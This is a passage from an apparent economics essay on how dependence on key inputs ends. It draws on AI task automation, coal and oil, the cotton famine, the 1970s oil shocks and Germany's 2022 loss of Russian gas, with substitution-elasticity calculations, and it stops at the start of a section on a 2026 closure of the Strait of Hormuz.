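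Thompson and colleagues show that Restrepo's condition can be weakened further, because machines need to do only a set of tasks that is enough to keep output growing. They doubt that computers could ever replace athletes, since people watch sport for the human struggle, but an economy can grow without more athletes. Jones and Tonetti list professional sport among the tasks that people may keep for decades, along with rewiring old buildings and caring for patients with dementia. Because their model uses one low elasticity for all tasks, it treats sport as just as essential as wiring, which is a much better example of a weak link.

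We cannot tell from history whether machines will take over the last essential task. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year since 1950, which is consistent with the share left to people shrinking forever without reaching zero. But the past pace may not be a good guide. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that their model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at all tasks together, whereas inventors would have strong reasons to work on the bottlenecks. This is Acemoglu's price effect, which draws inventors towards whatever is scarce. Coey adds that AI systems acting as digital workers could relieve the shortage of people directly.

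This is a serious objection, but a strong incentive doesn't guarantee quick success. Self-driving cars are one of Jones's own examples of slow change. Cars drove themselves in a US government competition in 2005, and more than twenty years later people still do most of the driving.

### Slow gains and quick harms

While weak links remain, income goes to the scarce tasks. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would soon read scans better. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and the rest becomes more valuable as scans get cheaper to read. Machines can be weak links too, and Jones gives the example of the equipment that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing computer chips.

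Jones warns that weak links may slow the benefits of AI but speed up the risks, because improving one link adds little to a chain's strength while breaking one can do great damage. For example, someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, without waiting for machines to master every other task. Jones does not estimate how large this risk is.

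The weak-link model can give a rough idea of how much larger the losses are than the gains. If the tasks computers do earn 3 per cent of income and the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, doing those tasks infinitely well would raise total output by 1.3 per cent. Losing half of what those tasks produce would cut total output by about 5 per cent. Losing nine-tenths would cut it by about 58 per cent, whereas Hulten's theorem would predict a loss of 2.7 per cent.

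The losses would be this large only if nobody took over the computers' tasks. Some offices could reduce the damage by going back to paper for a while, but people have forgotten how to do many of these tasks by hand and could never have done others fast enough. Computers' falling share of income is therefore good evidence that computing power does not yet dominate the economy's income, but not that the economy could do without computers.

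## How long dependence on coal and oil has lasted

People have relied on cheap computing for about fifty years, which is too short a time to show how such a dependence ends. The record for coal and oil is longer, but what it shows depends on how an ending is defined. Dependence on a fuel could be said to end when it supplies a smaller share of an economy's energy, when people use less of it in total, or when they could do without it if they had to.

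### Shares, totals and the ability to do without

Oil's share of the world's energy has fallen from about half in 1973 to less than a third today, according to the IMF's *Energy efficiency and fuel diversification help cushion the oil shock* (2026), which is based on a speech by the IMF's head.

The world used roughly 56 million barrels of oil a day in 1973. By 2025 it used 103 million, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, a yearly compilation of energy data. The population roughly doubled over the same period, so the average person now uses about a tenth less oil.

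Coal use has not fallen either. The International Energy Agency's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) puts world consumption at a record 8.84 billion tonnes in 2025. In December 2025 the agency expected a small decline in 2026, but it now forecasts a rise to 8.94 billion tonnes, partly because war in the Middle East has made natural gas expensive. Perez dates the end of coal's surge to 1874, so the 2025 record came about 150 years after coal stopped leading innovation.

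An economy's ability to do without an input is hard to observe, but one clue is how much energy it takes to produce a dollar of output. According to the IMF, it takes roughly half as much as in 1980, an improvement of about 1.5 per cent a year. The Energy Institute reports that over the past 75 years the world economy grew 14-fold while energy demand grew sixfold, so energy use per dollar of output fell by a little over half. The two sources may not measure output in the same way, but together they suggest that most of the improvement came after 1980.

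Using less energy per dollar of output reduces the harm a shortage can do, but it doesn't show that people could do without the energy they still use. People tend to replace a fuel first where that is easiest. Many power stations that burned oil in 1973 could switch to coal, gas or nuclear power, while aircraft could not. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* reports that petrochemicals and aviation drove most of that year's growth in oil demand, while demand for road fuel hardly grew. An economy may therefore need half as much oil per dollar of output as it once did, but find the remaining oil harder to replace.

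### Britain's exit from coal power

Britain shows that a country can give up a key input in one of its main uses. The world's first public coal-fired power station opened in London in 1882, and Britain's last, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, closed on 30 September 2024. Coal's share of British electricity was more than nine-tenths in 1950 and still about 40 per cent in 2012, then fell to zero in twelve years. Coal use of all kinds fell from a peak of about 220 million tonnes in 1956 to about 2 million in 2024.

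Prices caused much of Britain's shift away from coal. Gas from the North Sea and efficient new gas turbines made coal a poor choice for new power stations in the 1990s. From 2013 the government charged power companies a minimum price for their carbon emissions, which made old coal plants more expensive to run. Subsidised wind farms and European pollution rules further reduced the amount of power these plants generated. This supports the economists who expect dependence to weaken when prices change, though ministers set one of the most important prices, the one on carbon.

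British homes gave up coal more slowly than power companies did, because each family had to replace its own grate or boiler. When power companies gave up coal, households could keep their appliances.

Britain gave up coal but still depends on fossil fuels, with gas generating around 30 per cent of its electricity. Users can also return to coal because of prices, as American power companies did when gas prices rose 50 per cent in 2025. The Energy Institute records a 10 per cent increase in American coal consumption that year.

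### Whether new sources replace old ones

Most histories of energy describe a series of transitions. In the usual story, as the London Review of Books outlines it, people moved from muscle, wind and water to coal, then to oil and gas, and will move next to renewable energy. The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz rejects this story in *More and More and More* (2024). *The Accumulation of Energies* (Bickhardt, 2025) reports that the book caused considerable controversy among French environmental thinkers.

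Fressoz argues that each new source of energy adds to the old ones. In an interview with Drilled, a climate news outlet, he calls this symbiosis, because new sources often increase demand for old ones. Coal mines needed wooden props to hold up their tunnels, and by about 1900 British mines were using more timber for props than the English had burned as firewood in the 1750s. Cars replaced coal-burning trains on many journeys, but carmakers needed steel, and steelmakers needed coal.

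Steelmaking is still the second-largest use of coal, and the IEA attributes part of the growth in coal demand in 2025 to nickel production in Indonesia. Manufacturers use nickel in stainless steel and some electric car batteries, so switching from petrol to electric cars may slightly increase demand for coal. In China, chemical companies have made more of their products from coal in 2026 because oil became expensive.

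World totals so far support Fressoz's view. The head of the Energy Institute, quoted by Dalrymple (2026), said that coal, oil, gas, wind, solar, hydro and nuclear power had all reached record highs. The blog post *what transition* (2025) reports Fressoz's view that energy companies originally promoted the idea of a transition to put off meaningful change. He objects to the assumption that building renewable energy will make the older fuels go away, not to renewable energy itself.

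Critics reply that world totals hide what happened in particular places. Ahmed, in *The Delusion of “No Energy Transition”*, argues that there have been real and rapid transitions all over the world, past and present, and Jacobin's *Another Energy Transition Is Possible* (2026) calls Fressoz's claims ahistorical and his pessimism unwarranted. Coal figures support Ahmed's argument. Britain's exit from coal was complete, but it does not show in the world total. China's yearly coal output has risen by more than a billion tonnes since 2020, over four times what Britain burned in its peak year.

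Part of the dispute comes from how statisticians count energy. The Energy Institute puts fossil fuels at 86 per cent of the world's energy supply in 2025. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* (2026) points out that this is a record low, though the share was already down to 91 per cent in 1986. It adds that the method inflates the importance of fossil fuels by counting all the energy in the fuel, including what escapes as heat.

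Suppose a country gets half its electricity from coal and half from solar panels, and its coal plants turn 40 per cent of the energy in coal into electricity. For every 100 units of electricity, it burns coal containing 125 units of energy and gets 50 units from solar panels. Coal then makes up 71 per cent of the energy supply, although it generates only half the electricity.

The method exaggerates the share, but that doesn't explain why coal tonnage keeps rising. Fressoz is right that no major fuel has yet gone into lasting decline worldwide because another arrived. That is weak evidence about what will happen next, since until recently few governments had tried to phase out a fuel. Those that tried, such as Britain, made quick progress, and coal fell below 10 per cent of the European Union's electricity generation for the first time in 2025.

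The pattern of dependence on coal and oil may break first in electricity generation. According to the IEA, renewable and nuclear generation grew by more than total world electricity generation in 2025, so generation from coal fell. It fell in both China and India, the first time in half a century that both had declined in the same year. A single year is weak evidence of a lasting change, and part of India's fall came from an early and strong monsoon, which reduced the need for air conditioning and filled the dams.

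Rising totals are also a poor way to choose between theories. They fit Perez's account, in which people go on using a key input long after its wave has passed. They also fit lock-in, and they fit the economists' view, since people may burn more coal simply because it is cheap. In Hassler and colleagues' world model, use of a natural resource rises for a long time even though users can replace it fairly easily in the long run. As people accumulate machines and skills, they find more to do with the resource while it is still abundant. To tell the theories apart, we need to look at what people did when an input suddenly became scarce or expensive.

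### Inventing around a blockade

The American Civil War tested how much Britain's cotton industry depended on one supplier. In 1860 the industry bought 77 per cent of its raw cotton from the American South and 17 per cent from India. After the war began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the southern ports. The output of the British mills fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of workers lost their jobs or went onto short time.

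India was the only other large supplier, and its cotton was poorly suited to British machines. The seeds were small and clung to the fibre, and the bales arrived full of leaves and dirt, some of which middlemen had added to increase the weight. In *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, Hanlon (2014) asked whether inventors responded. He sorted British patents for preparing and spinning cotton between 1855 and 1876 into 22 groups. Three groups covered machines that dealt with the problems of Indian cotton: gins, which remove seeds; openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean the fibre; and the parts of carding machines that take out dirt.

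Before the war, those three groups accounted for 4 to 6 per cent of the patents. Their share rose above 15 per cent during the war, peaked in 1863 and was back to 6 per cent by 1867. Relative to the other groups, they had about three times as many patents during the war as their record before and after it would suggest. Chance could have played a part in a result based on only three groups, so Hanlon repeated the test on all 1,540 possible sets of three. Hardly any showed as large a rise.

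The inventions reached the factories quickly. The machine maker Dobson & Barlow sold no gins before the war and went through four designs in four years. It also took orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines already in use. Hanlon estimates that mills lost 22 per cent of the weight of Indian cotton as waste in 1862, compared with 9.6 per cent for other cotton. By 1866–68 the loss on Indian cotton had fallen to between 15.5 and 17.9 per cent.

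The price changes are hard to explain without the inventions. Indian cotton at first became cheaper relative to American cotton, as expected when its relative supply rose. From late 1862 its relative price recovered, and it stayed at or above the pre-war ratio until 1874 even though Indian cotton was still relatively more plentiful than before. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but their supplies were too small to attract much invention, and their relative prices stayed low.

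This strongly supports the view that scarcity redirects invention. Inventors made the more plentiful Indian cotton easier to use rather than looking for ways to get more cloth out of scarce American cotton. This response is Acemoglu's market size effect, which he expects when two inputs are good substitutes. Hanlon cites an earlier estimate of about 2 for the elasticity of substitution between the two cottons, and his own rough estimates are higher.

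The cotton mills are evidence against lock-in. If adopting one kind of cotton had tied the mills to it, they should have stayed with Indian cotton after paying to adapt their machines. Instead, India's share of British imports returned to its pre-war level by the late 1870s. But two circumstances made adapting easier in this case. Many people in Britain thought the end of slavery would make American cotton scarce and expensive for good, so inventors could expect the market for new machines to outlast the war. A shortage that everyone expects to end within months gives much less reason to invent. The mills also only had to replace one kind of cotton with another. Even this quick response came too late to save the jobs lost in the worst years, and those losses are what matter for fragility.

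### Energy saving after 1973

When the price of oil jumped in 1973, oil had no substitute as close as Indian cotton was for American cotton, so Americans responded mainly by using less energy for each thing they made. To measure this, Hassler and colleagues took the amounts and prices of the labour, capital and fossil fuel that the United States used each year and calculated how good its fuel-saving technology must have been to produce the recorded output.

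The calculation uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.02, which means that firms can hardly replace fuel at all within a year. On that basis, fuel-saving technology improved by 0.1 per cent a year between 1949 and 1973 and by 2.54 per cent a year from 1973 to 2009. A barrel of oil therefore went about two and a half times as far in 2009 as in 1973, whereas at the earlier rate it would have gone about 4 per cent further.

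Under this method, anything that raised output per unit of fuel counts as technology. A country would look more efficient if it stopped making steel and imported it instead, or if its people spent more on haircuts and less on refrigerators. Hassler and colleagues checked manufacturing on its own and found a similar but less pronounced change after 1973. Shifts between industries therefore explain some of the improvement, but probably not most of it.

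The improvement began almost as soon as oil became expensive, after decades of little change, which favours the economists who trust prices. This timing also bears on how replaceable fuel becomes over time. Hassler and colleagues cite a climate model that assumes an elasticity of 0.4 over ten years. That is far higher than 0.02, but still low enough that users would spend a growing share of their income on a fuel as it became scarce. In their own model, it takes decades of invention to hold that share steady, as an elasticity of one would.

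American dependence on fossil fuel became lighter without ending. Consumption went on growing after 1973, only more slowly.

### Clean and dirty engines

Cars are a harder case than power stations because they have millions of separate owners. In *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change*, Aghion, Dechezlepretre and colleagues (2016) examined whether higher fuel prices turn carmakers away from petrol. They collected patents from car-industry firms across 80 countries over several decades and separated "clean" inventions, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars, from "dirty" ones, for the internal combustion engine.

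Fuel taxes differ greatly between countries, so a firm that sells mainly in Europe faces higher fuel prices than one that sells mainly in the United States. This lets the researchers compare firms in the same year instead of relying only on the few jumps in the world oil price. Firms that faced higher fuel prices, taxes included, produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones.

Firms that already held many dirty patents also tended to produce more of them, as did firms surrounded by others working on combustion engines. Engineers build on what they and their neighbours know, so their knowledge can tie a carmaker to petrol even if its customers would happily drive something else.

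The car industry provides evidence for both sides. It suggests that higher fuel prices can overcome a technology's head start, but the larger the head start, the higher prices have to be or the longer they have to stay high. Aghion and colleagues simulated how far fuel prices would have had to rise for clean technology to overtake dirty within fifteen years, and found a rise of about 40 per cent above the 2005 level. The simulation tracked patents rather than cars on the road, so drivers would have taken longer still to switch.

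That change has now begun. People bought more than 20 million electric cars in 2025, and consumption of petrol and diesel in China has fallen for two years running, according to the Energy Institute. The war in the Middle East has cut oil use much faster, but less permanently. In October 2026 the IEA expected the world to use 2.6 million barrels a day less in 2026 than in 2025, and then 2 million more in 2027 than in 2026, according to Chapman (2026), in *Energy agency lowers world oil demand forecast for the year*. That would leave oil use 0.6 per cent below its 2025 level. Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) reports the agency's view that electric cars and more efficient engines are slowing the recovery in road fuel. Most of the drop seems to come from people who are temporarily going without oil, and a smaller part from people who no longer need it.

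### Plants that already exist

Even if every new car, boiler and power station ran without fossil fuel, the existing ones would keep burning it until they wore out. Researchers call the carbon dioxide they would release "committed emissions", which is one way to measure how much future dependence people have already built.

In a 2019 article in *Nature*, Dan Tong and colleagues estimated how much carbon dioxide the world's existing power stations, factories, vehicles and other fossil-fuel equipment would emit if owners ran them as hard and for as long as they had in the past. The total was about 658 billion tonnes. More than half would come from power stations, and China's equipment would account for about 41 per cent of the total. Power stations that companies had planned or begun to build would add another 188 billion tonnes. Energy use released a little over 38 billion tonnes in 2025,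 so 658 billion tonnes is about seventeen years of emissions at the current rate.

Future emissions from existing equipment depend on how long and how hard owners run it, so "committed" is too strong a word for them. Estimates range from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Owners decide partly on the basis of fuel prices and taxes, and British power companies closed several coal plants early when the carbon price rose. However, once a plant is built, it is worth running as long as its sales cover fuel and upkeep. This makes it much harder for a new wind farm to undercut an old coal plant than a new one, which must also recover the cost of construction.

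Committed emissions are good evidence that dependence ends slowly, but they don't favour lock-in over the economists' view. The firm that replaced 5 per cent of its boilers each year would also have had large committed emissions, even though it was responding to the price of fuel the whole time. The theories differ about what people build next. An economy locked into coal would replace an old coal plant with a new one even when something else was cheaper. The 188 billion tonnes from planned power stations aren't clear evidence of this, because in 2019 coal was still the cheapest choice in many of the places where companies planned to build.

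Old power plants can also protect an economy when a different fuel runs short. As gas became scarce in 2026, power companies in Japan and Korea ran their spare coal plants harder, according to the IEA. This prolonged both countries' use of coal but eased the effects of the gas shortage.

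## How much output is lost when a key input is cut

An economy loses more output when an input is cut if it lacks spare plants like those in Japan and Korea. Economists can use the input's cost share and elasticity of substitution to estimate the loss.

Suppose fuel makes up 5 per cent of an economy's costs and the supply suddenly halves, while the economy keeps all its workers and machines. A common way to model this is a constant-elasticity production function, which assumes that the elasticity stays the same however scarce fuel becomes:

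Y = (s × xʳ + 1 − s) to the power 1 ÷ r, where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here Y is output as a fraction of its level before the cut, s is fuel's cost share before the cut (0.05), x is the fraction of the fuel that remains (0.5), and σ is the elasticity of substitution between fuel and all other inputs.

With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1. Half to the power −1 is 2, so the bracket comes to 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 = 1.05. Output is 1 ÷ 1.05, or 95.2 per cent of its former level.

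With an elasticity of 0.1, the economy loses about 30 per cent of its output. Here r is −9 and half to the power −9 is 512, so the bracket is 0.05 × 512 + 0.95 = 26.55. Raising that to the power −1/9 gives 0.695, the fraction of output that remains.

The formula divides by zero when the elasticity σ is exactly 1, but as σ approaches 1, output approaches 0.5 to the power 0.05, or 0.966 of its original level. When σ is zero, output halves along with the fuel.

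| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost | Fuel's cost share after the cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.4 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 0.5 | 4.8 per cent | 9.5 per cent |
| 0.1 | 30.5 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 0 | 50 per cent | 100 per cent |

Lowering the elasticity from 1 to 0.5 barely changes the loss, but lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies the loss by six. The size of the cut matters just as much. At an elasticity of 0.1, losing a tenth of the fuel reduces output by only 0.8 per cent, while losing half reduces it by about 36 times as much.

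The last column is useful for checking forecasts. A forecast that this economy will lose 30 per cent of its output implies that nearly all its income will go to whoever sells the remaining fuel.

### Averaging the share before and after

Hulten's theorem, which multiplies the cut by the cost share, goes wrong for large cuts because it leaves the share at 5 per cent throughout. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, derived a better estimate that uses the average of the share before the cut and the share after it:

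change in log output ≈ ½ × (share before + share after) × change in log input

The first barrels an economy loses reduce output by roughly what fuel's old share implies, and the last ones by what its new, higher share implies. The average of the two shares can therefore be used to estimate the loss from the whole cut. In the example with an elasticity of 0.1, the average of 5 and 96 per cent is about 51 per cent. Halving the fuel changes its logarithm by −0.69, and multiplying this by the average share gives an estimated change in log output of −0.35. That is a loss of about 30 per cent, very close to the exact answer.

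This method doesn't require knowing the elasticity, because the rise in the share already reflects it. But nobody can observe the new share until the shock has happened, so forecasters still have to guess it.

Baqaee and Farhi applied the method to the oil shocks of the 1970s. Crude oil rose from $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to $11 in 1974, after the OPEC countries acted together, and reached $37 in 1980 after more OPEC cuts, the Iranian revolution and Iraq's invasion of Iran. World spending on crude rose from 1.8 per cent of GDP in 1972 to 7.6 per cent in 1979. They estimated the cut in supply at 13 per cent, based on how far world oil production fell below its trend between 1973 and 1980.

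Multiplying the 13 per cent cut by the old share of 1.8 per cent gives a loss of 0.23 per cent of world output. Using the average share of 4.7 per cent gives 0.61 per cent. Baqaee and Farhi admit that one could quibble with the 13 per cent, but using the average share makes the loss 2.6 times as large whatever the size of the cut.

The same figures suggest that oil was hard to replace, because a 13 per cent shortfall would raise oil's share that much only if the elasticity were about 0.08. The true elasticity was higher if buyers also pushed up the price by hoarding oil for fear of worse shortages.

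Even the corrected loss looks small beside the recessions of the 1970s. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reports that American GDP shrank by 2.5 per cent after the first oil shock. A national recession and a loss of world output over several years are different measures, but the gap is large. One reason is that Baqaee and Farhi's calculation assumes that all workers and machines stay in use. In practice, households with higher fuel bills spent less on other things, above all cars, and carmakers cut jobs as sales fell. Moll and colleagues cite James Hamilton's finding that a fall in car purchases accounted for much of the drop in GDP after past oil shocks. Central banks often raised interest rates at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much of each recession was due to oil.

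In Baqaee and Farhi's model of 88 American industries, a large setback in oil and gas cuts total output far more than an equal setback in retail trade, though the two industries have similar sales. Nearly every industry uses oil, so customers cannot avoid a shortage by buying different goods. Oil producers also buy relatively little from other industries, so sending them more materials does little to restore supply.

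### Factories short of parts

Oil shocks unfold over years, but many supply failures last weeks. Some firms can adjust very little in that time, as the earthquake and tsunami in north-east Japan showed in March 2011. The economists Christoph Boehm, Aaron Flaaen and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar studied the American subsidiaries of Japanese multinationals, which relied on parts from Japan. In the months after the earthquake, the subsidiaries' output fell roughly one for one with their imports, as it would if the elasticity of substitution were zero.

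This is strong evidence because the earthquake cut supply without directly changing what Americans wanted to buy. Baqaee and Farhi cite it along with work by Enghin Atalay, who estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.4 to 0.8 between materials and a firm's own labour and capital, but found that firms could hardly replace one material with another. Car parts are an extreme case because a gearbox for one model does not fit the next, whereas Norwegian gas burns like Russian gas. The subsidiaries also expected deliveries to resume, so they had little reason to redesign their products.

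The damage was smaller for Japan as a whole. Vasco Carvalho and colleagues estimated that the disruption that spread through supply chains cut the country's growth by just under half a percentage point over the following year.

An economy can substitute away from a scarce input even when no single factory can, because production can shift to factories that use less of it. Suppose two glassmakers each make 100 bottles a day. One burns 1 unit of gas per bottle and the other burns 3, and neither can change its furnace. If the gas supply falls from 400 units to 300 and each firm cuts output by a quarter, they make 150 bottles between them. But if the efficient firm has enough spare capacity to make 150 bottles, the other can make 50 with the remaining gas, and total output stays at 200. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that an economy can have an elasticity of substitution as high as 1 even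 if every firm uses its inputs in fixed proportions.

### Germany's gas: the forecasts

In 2022 German politicians had to decide whether individual factories or the whole economy gave a better guide to the damage from losing Russian gas. Russia supplied about 55 per cent of Germany's gas, and Germany had no terminal for unloading liquefied gas from ships. Less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022), in *What if?*, estimated that losing all Russian energy would cut German GDP by between 0.5 and 3 per cent in the short run. GDP had fallen by 4.5 per cent in 2020, during the pandemic.

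Their simplest argument used the constant-elasticity formula, with gas at about 1 per cent of national spending. A 20 per cent cut in the gas supply would reduce output by 20 per cent at an elasticity of zero, 2.7 per cent at 0.05 and 0.2 per cent at 1. They also used the average-share method, which gives a loss of about 1 per cent if gas imports fall by 30 per cent and gas's share of spending rises from 1.2 to 4.8 per cent.

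Industry leaders expected far worse. Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemical company BASF, asked whether Germans knowingly wanted to "destroy our entire economy". Many feared a cascade in which, for example, a gas shortage would stop the glassworks and leave drug makers without bottles.

In *Economic consequences of a sudden stop of energy imports*, Krebs (2022) estimated that disrupted production would reduce GDP by 3.2 to 8 per cent, and that lower spending could reduce it by another 2 to 4 per cent. A study by the consultancy Prognos forecast a loss of 12.7 per cent. A trade union federation funded Krebs's study and a business association funded the Prognos one, and Moll and colleagues argue that both groups had an interest in high estimates. But the German central bank, which had no such sponsor, still forecast a loss of 5.1 per cent.

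### What happened when the gas stopped

Russia began cutting the flow of gas through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped it at the end of August. Explosions destroyed the pipeline in September. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany used 20 per cent less gas than in the same months of the three previous years. Industry used 26 per cent less, and households and small businesses 17 per cent less. Moll and his co-authors had expected power stations to use 45 per cent less, but they used only 2 per cent less because a drought and repairs to French reactors had left Europe short of other electricity.

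German GDP grew by nearly 2 per cent in 2022, but it fell by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and then stagnated. Output in the most energy-intensive industries, such as chemicals, metals and paper, dropped by close to 20 per cent, but the rest of industry declined only slightly. Losses did not spread further partly because firms imported the products that take the most gas to make. BASF cut ammonia production in Germany, made more in its plants abroad and bought the rest from other countries.

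Gas rose from about 1 per cent of national spending to about 4 per cent at its peak, much as Bachmann and colleagues had assumed. With a 20 per cent cut in gas use, that rise implies an elasticity of substitution between gas and other inputs of roughly 0.14. If the elasticity had been 0.05, the same cut would have raised gas to about 41 per cent of all spending.

Moll and Schularick had helped write the 2022 forecast, so they were judging their own work. Tarek Hassan, an outside economist, also concluded in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (2023) that events had borne out the forecast. He wrote that the shock may have been major for BASF but was not for the economy as a whole. He added that good policy was essential, because such forecasts assume that high prices still give people a reason to use less.

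Germany's relief scheme preserved the incentive to save energy. A household that had used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and whose price rose from 5 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour got a fixed credit of €1,040, which was 80 per cent of its past use times the 13 cents by which the new price exceeded 12 cents. Each kilowatt-hour it saved still cut its bill by 25 cents, compared with only 12 cents under a price cap at that level. But the scheme did not fully start until January 2023, so it cannot explain the savings of the previous autumn.

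### Mild weather and imported gas

Moll and colleagues tested some critics' claim that Germany was lucky with the weather in 2022, and estimate that mild weather accounted for about 18 terawatt-hours, or 13 per cent, of that year's gas saving. They used heating degree days, which measure how far and for how long the temperature stays below 18°C. Germany had 2,736 in 2022, against about 2,850 expected from the long-run warming trend. Measured against the average of the previous decade, which was colder, mild weather would explain about a fifth of the saving. In December 2022, which was unusually cold, Germans burned 107 terawatt-hours of gas, compared with the 123 they would normally have burned at that temperature.

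Another of their claims, that Germany could have managed without Russian gas from April 2022, depends more on luck. They calculate that Germany's stores would still have held about 60 terawatt-hours at the end of the winter, but they also estimate that a year as cold as 2021 would have used about 61 terawatt-hours more. An April embargo followed by a cold winter would therefore have emptied the stores unless people had saved more gas than they did, which they probably would have done at higher prices.

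A more serious objection is that other imports replaced most of the gas Russia cut off. The cuts removed supplies equal to 41 per cent of normal consumption, but extra gas from Norway, the United States and other countries reduced the loss to a fifth. At the elasticity of 0.14 that the spending figures imply, a 20 per cent cut would reduce output by about 0.5 per cent, and a 41 per cent cut would reduce it by nearly 4 per cent.

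The forecasts also differed less than they seemed to. Krebs included a second scenario in which Germany could easily replace Russian gas, and there the production loss was only 1.2 to 3 per cent of GDP, almost entirely within the range in *What if?*. Germany's experience is therefore good evidence against an elasticity of zero, but it did not test Krebs's worst case.

### How much Germany lost

Economists still disagree about the size of Germany's loss, mainly because they compare GDP with different baselines. Krebs and Weber (2024), in *Can Price Controls Be Optimal?*, point out that an economy can lose output without shrinking if it would otherwise have grown. They compared GDP with the spring 2022 forecast by the country's main research institutes and found a shortfall of 4.1 per cent over the following year. The same method gives shortfalls of 2.5 per cent for the pandemic and 5.8 per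 cent for the 2008 financial crisis.

Krebs and Weber are right to compare output with what would have happened otherwise. But the institutes expected a strong recovery from the pandemic, so measuring against their forecasts counts any shortfall in that recovery as a cost of the energy crisis. It also includes the effect of higher interest rates, which Krebs and Weber consider part of the crisis because energy prices drove much of the inflation. Bachmann and colleagues had asked only how much worse things would be if Russian gas stopped. Moll and colleagues accept that the original forecast's biggest omission was how lower household spending feeds back into jobs and production. The loss was probably larger than the flat GDP figures suggest, but smaller than 4.1 per cent if one counts only the end of Russian gas.

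GDP also misses part of the harm because it measures what a country produces, not what its people can afford. Replacing Russian gas kept Germany's factories running, but it was expensive. The country's bill for imported energy rose from €70 billion in 2021 to €137 billion in 2022, an increase that Krebs and Weber put at about 2 per cent of national income. Real wages fell by 4 per cent, the largest drop since records began in 1950.

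Germany's heavy industry has not recovered. Output in energy-intensive industries was 15.2 per cent lower in March 2026 than in February 2022, according to official figures in Clean Energy Wire's *Energy-intensive industries in Germany see 15-percent production fall*. Chemical Processing's *German energy intensive sectors face job losses amid rising costs* reports that these industries had lost about 53,200 jobs, or 6.3 per cent. Oil refining was an exception and grew by almost a quarter. Energy-intensive output fell another 1.7 per cent in July 2026 from the month before, according to *Production in July 2026* (2026) by the statistical office Destatis. By then the 2026 oil shock was adding to firms' costs.

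These lasting losses come partly from the adjustment that protected everyone else. When a company closes an ammonia plant and imports ammonia instead, its customers are unaffected but its workers lose their jobs. Other industries have since weakened too. Output across all of German industry fell by 9.5 per cent over the same four years, which implies a fall of roughly 8 per cent outside the energy-intensive branches. This might be a slow version of the cascade, or the result of weak demand and foreign competition. We can't tell which from the totals, but the separation between heavy industry and the rest looks less complete than it did in 2023.

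Germany could import ammonia because other countries still had cheap gas to make it with. In a worldwide shortage, as with oil in the 1970s, there may be nobody to buy from. Oil also takes a larger share of spending than gas. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.05, the loss from a 20 per cent cut in an input is 2.7 per cent if the input's share of spending is 1 per cent, and 4.5 per cent if its share is 2 per cent.

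### Whether energy matters more than its cost

Robert Ayres and the physicist Reiner Kümmel think economists underestimate how much energy contributes to output, even when there is no shortage. In standard theory, if energy is 5 per cent of costs, using 1 per cent more of it raises output by about 0.05 per cent. Kümmel estimates that in Germany, Japan and the United States the increase is a third of a per cent or more. He also estimates that extra labour raises output by far less than labour's share of costs would suggest.

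Ayres and Benjamin Warr made a related case in 2005 using American data starting in 1900. They measured "useful work", the part of the energy that moves or heats something and is not wasted. Using only useful work, capital and labour, they reproduced American growth up to the mid-1970s quite accurately. Economists usually have to attribute much of that growth to technical progress that their models don't explain.

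Kümmel argues that cost shares are misleading because firms cannot freely choose their mix of inputs. A machine cannot run beyond its capacity, and a firm cannot automate more than current technology allows. If these limits keep firms from using the most profitable mix, energy's share of their costs need not match its contribution to output.

Critics reply that firms would then be passing up large profits. Suppose a factory with sales of £10 million spends £500,000 a year on energy. One per cent more energy would cost £5,000. If that raised output by a third of a per cent, the factory would produce about £33,000 more goods, and the owner would keep buying energy until the gain disappeared. Kümmel can answer that the machines are already running at full capacity. But then the owner needs more machines as well as more energy, and the extra output comes from both.

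The statistics are also open to doubt. Output, capital and energy use rose together for most of the twentieth century, so many different formulas fit the data. Growth itself raises energy use, because richer people buy bigger houses and more cars. Useful work increases when engines waste less fuel, so Ayres and Warr counted some technical progress as growth in an input.

David Stern and Astrid Kander studied two centuries of Swedish data and reached a position between the two sides. They estimated an elasticity of substitution below one between energy and the other inputs. While energy was scarce, it limited growth, and its expansion explains much of Sweden's growth before about 1950. Once energy became plentiful, other kinds of progress mattered more. Their estimate fits the German and oil-shock evidence without implying that firms passed up profits for decades, since cutting an input that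 makes up 5 per cent of costs can still reduce output by 30 per cent if it is hard enough to replace.

The two views differ most clearly on what happens when energy gets cheaper. If Kümmel is right, output should rise a good deal when a lower price leads firms to use more energy. If energy is simply hard to replace, extra supplies should raise output much less than shortages reduce it. Baqaee and Farhi cite Hamilton's finding that oil price increases affect the economy much more than decreases do, which favours the second view.

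## What the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz cost buyers and sellers of oil

When Russia cut off gas to Germany, Germany could buy more from other countries. In 2026 a war cut off several of the world's largest oil exporters at once, and buyers everywhere competed for the remaining oil. The countries around the Persian Gulf could not ship the product their economies depend on.

### From February to December

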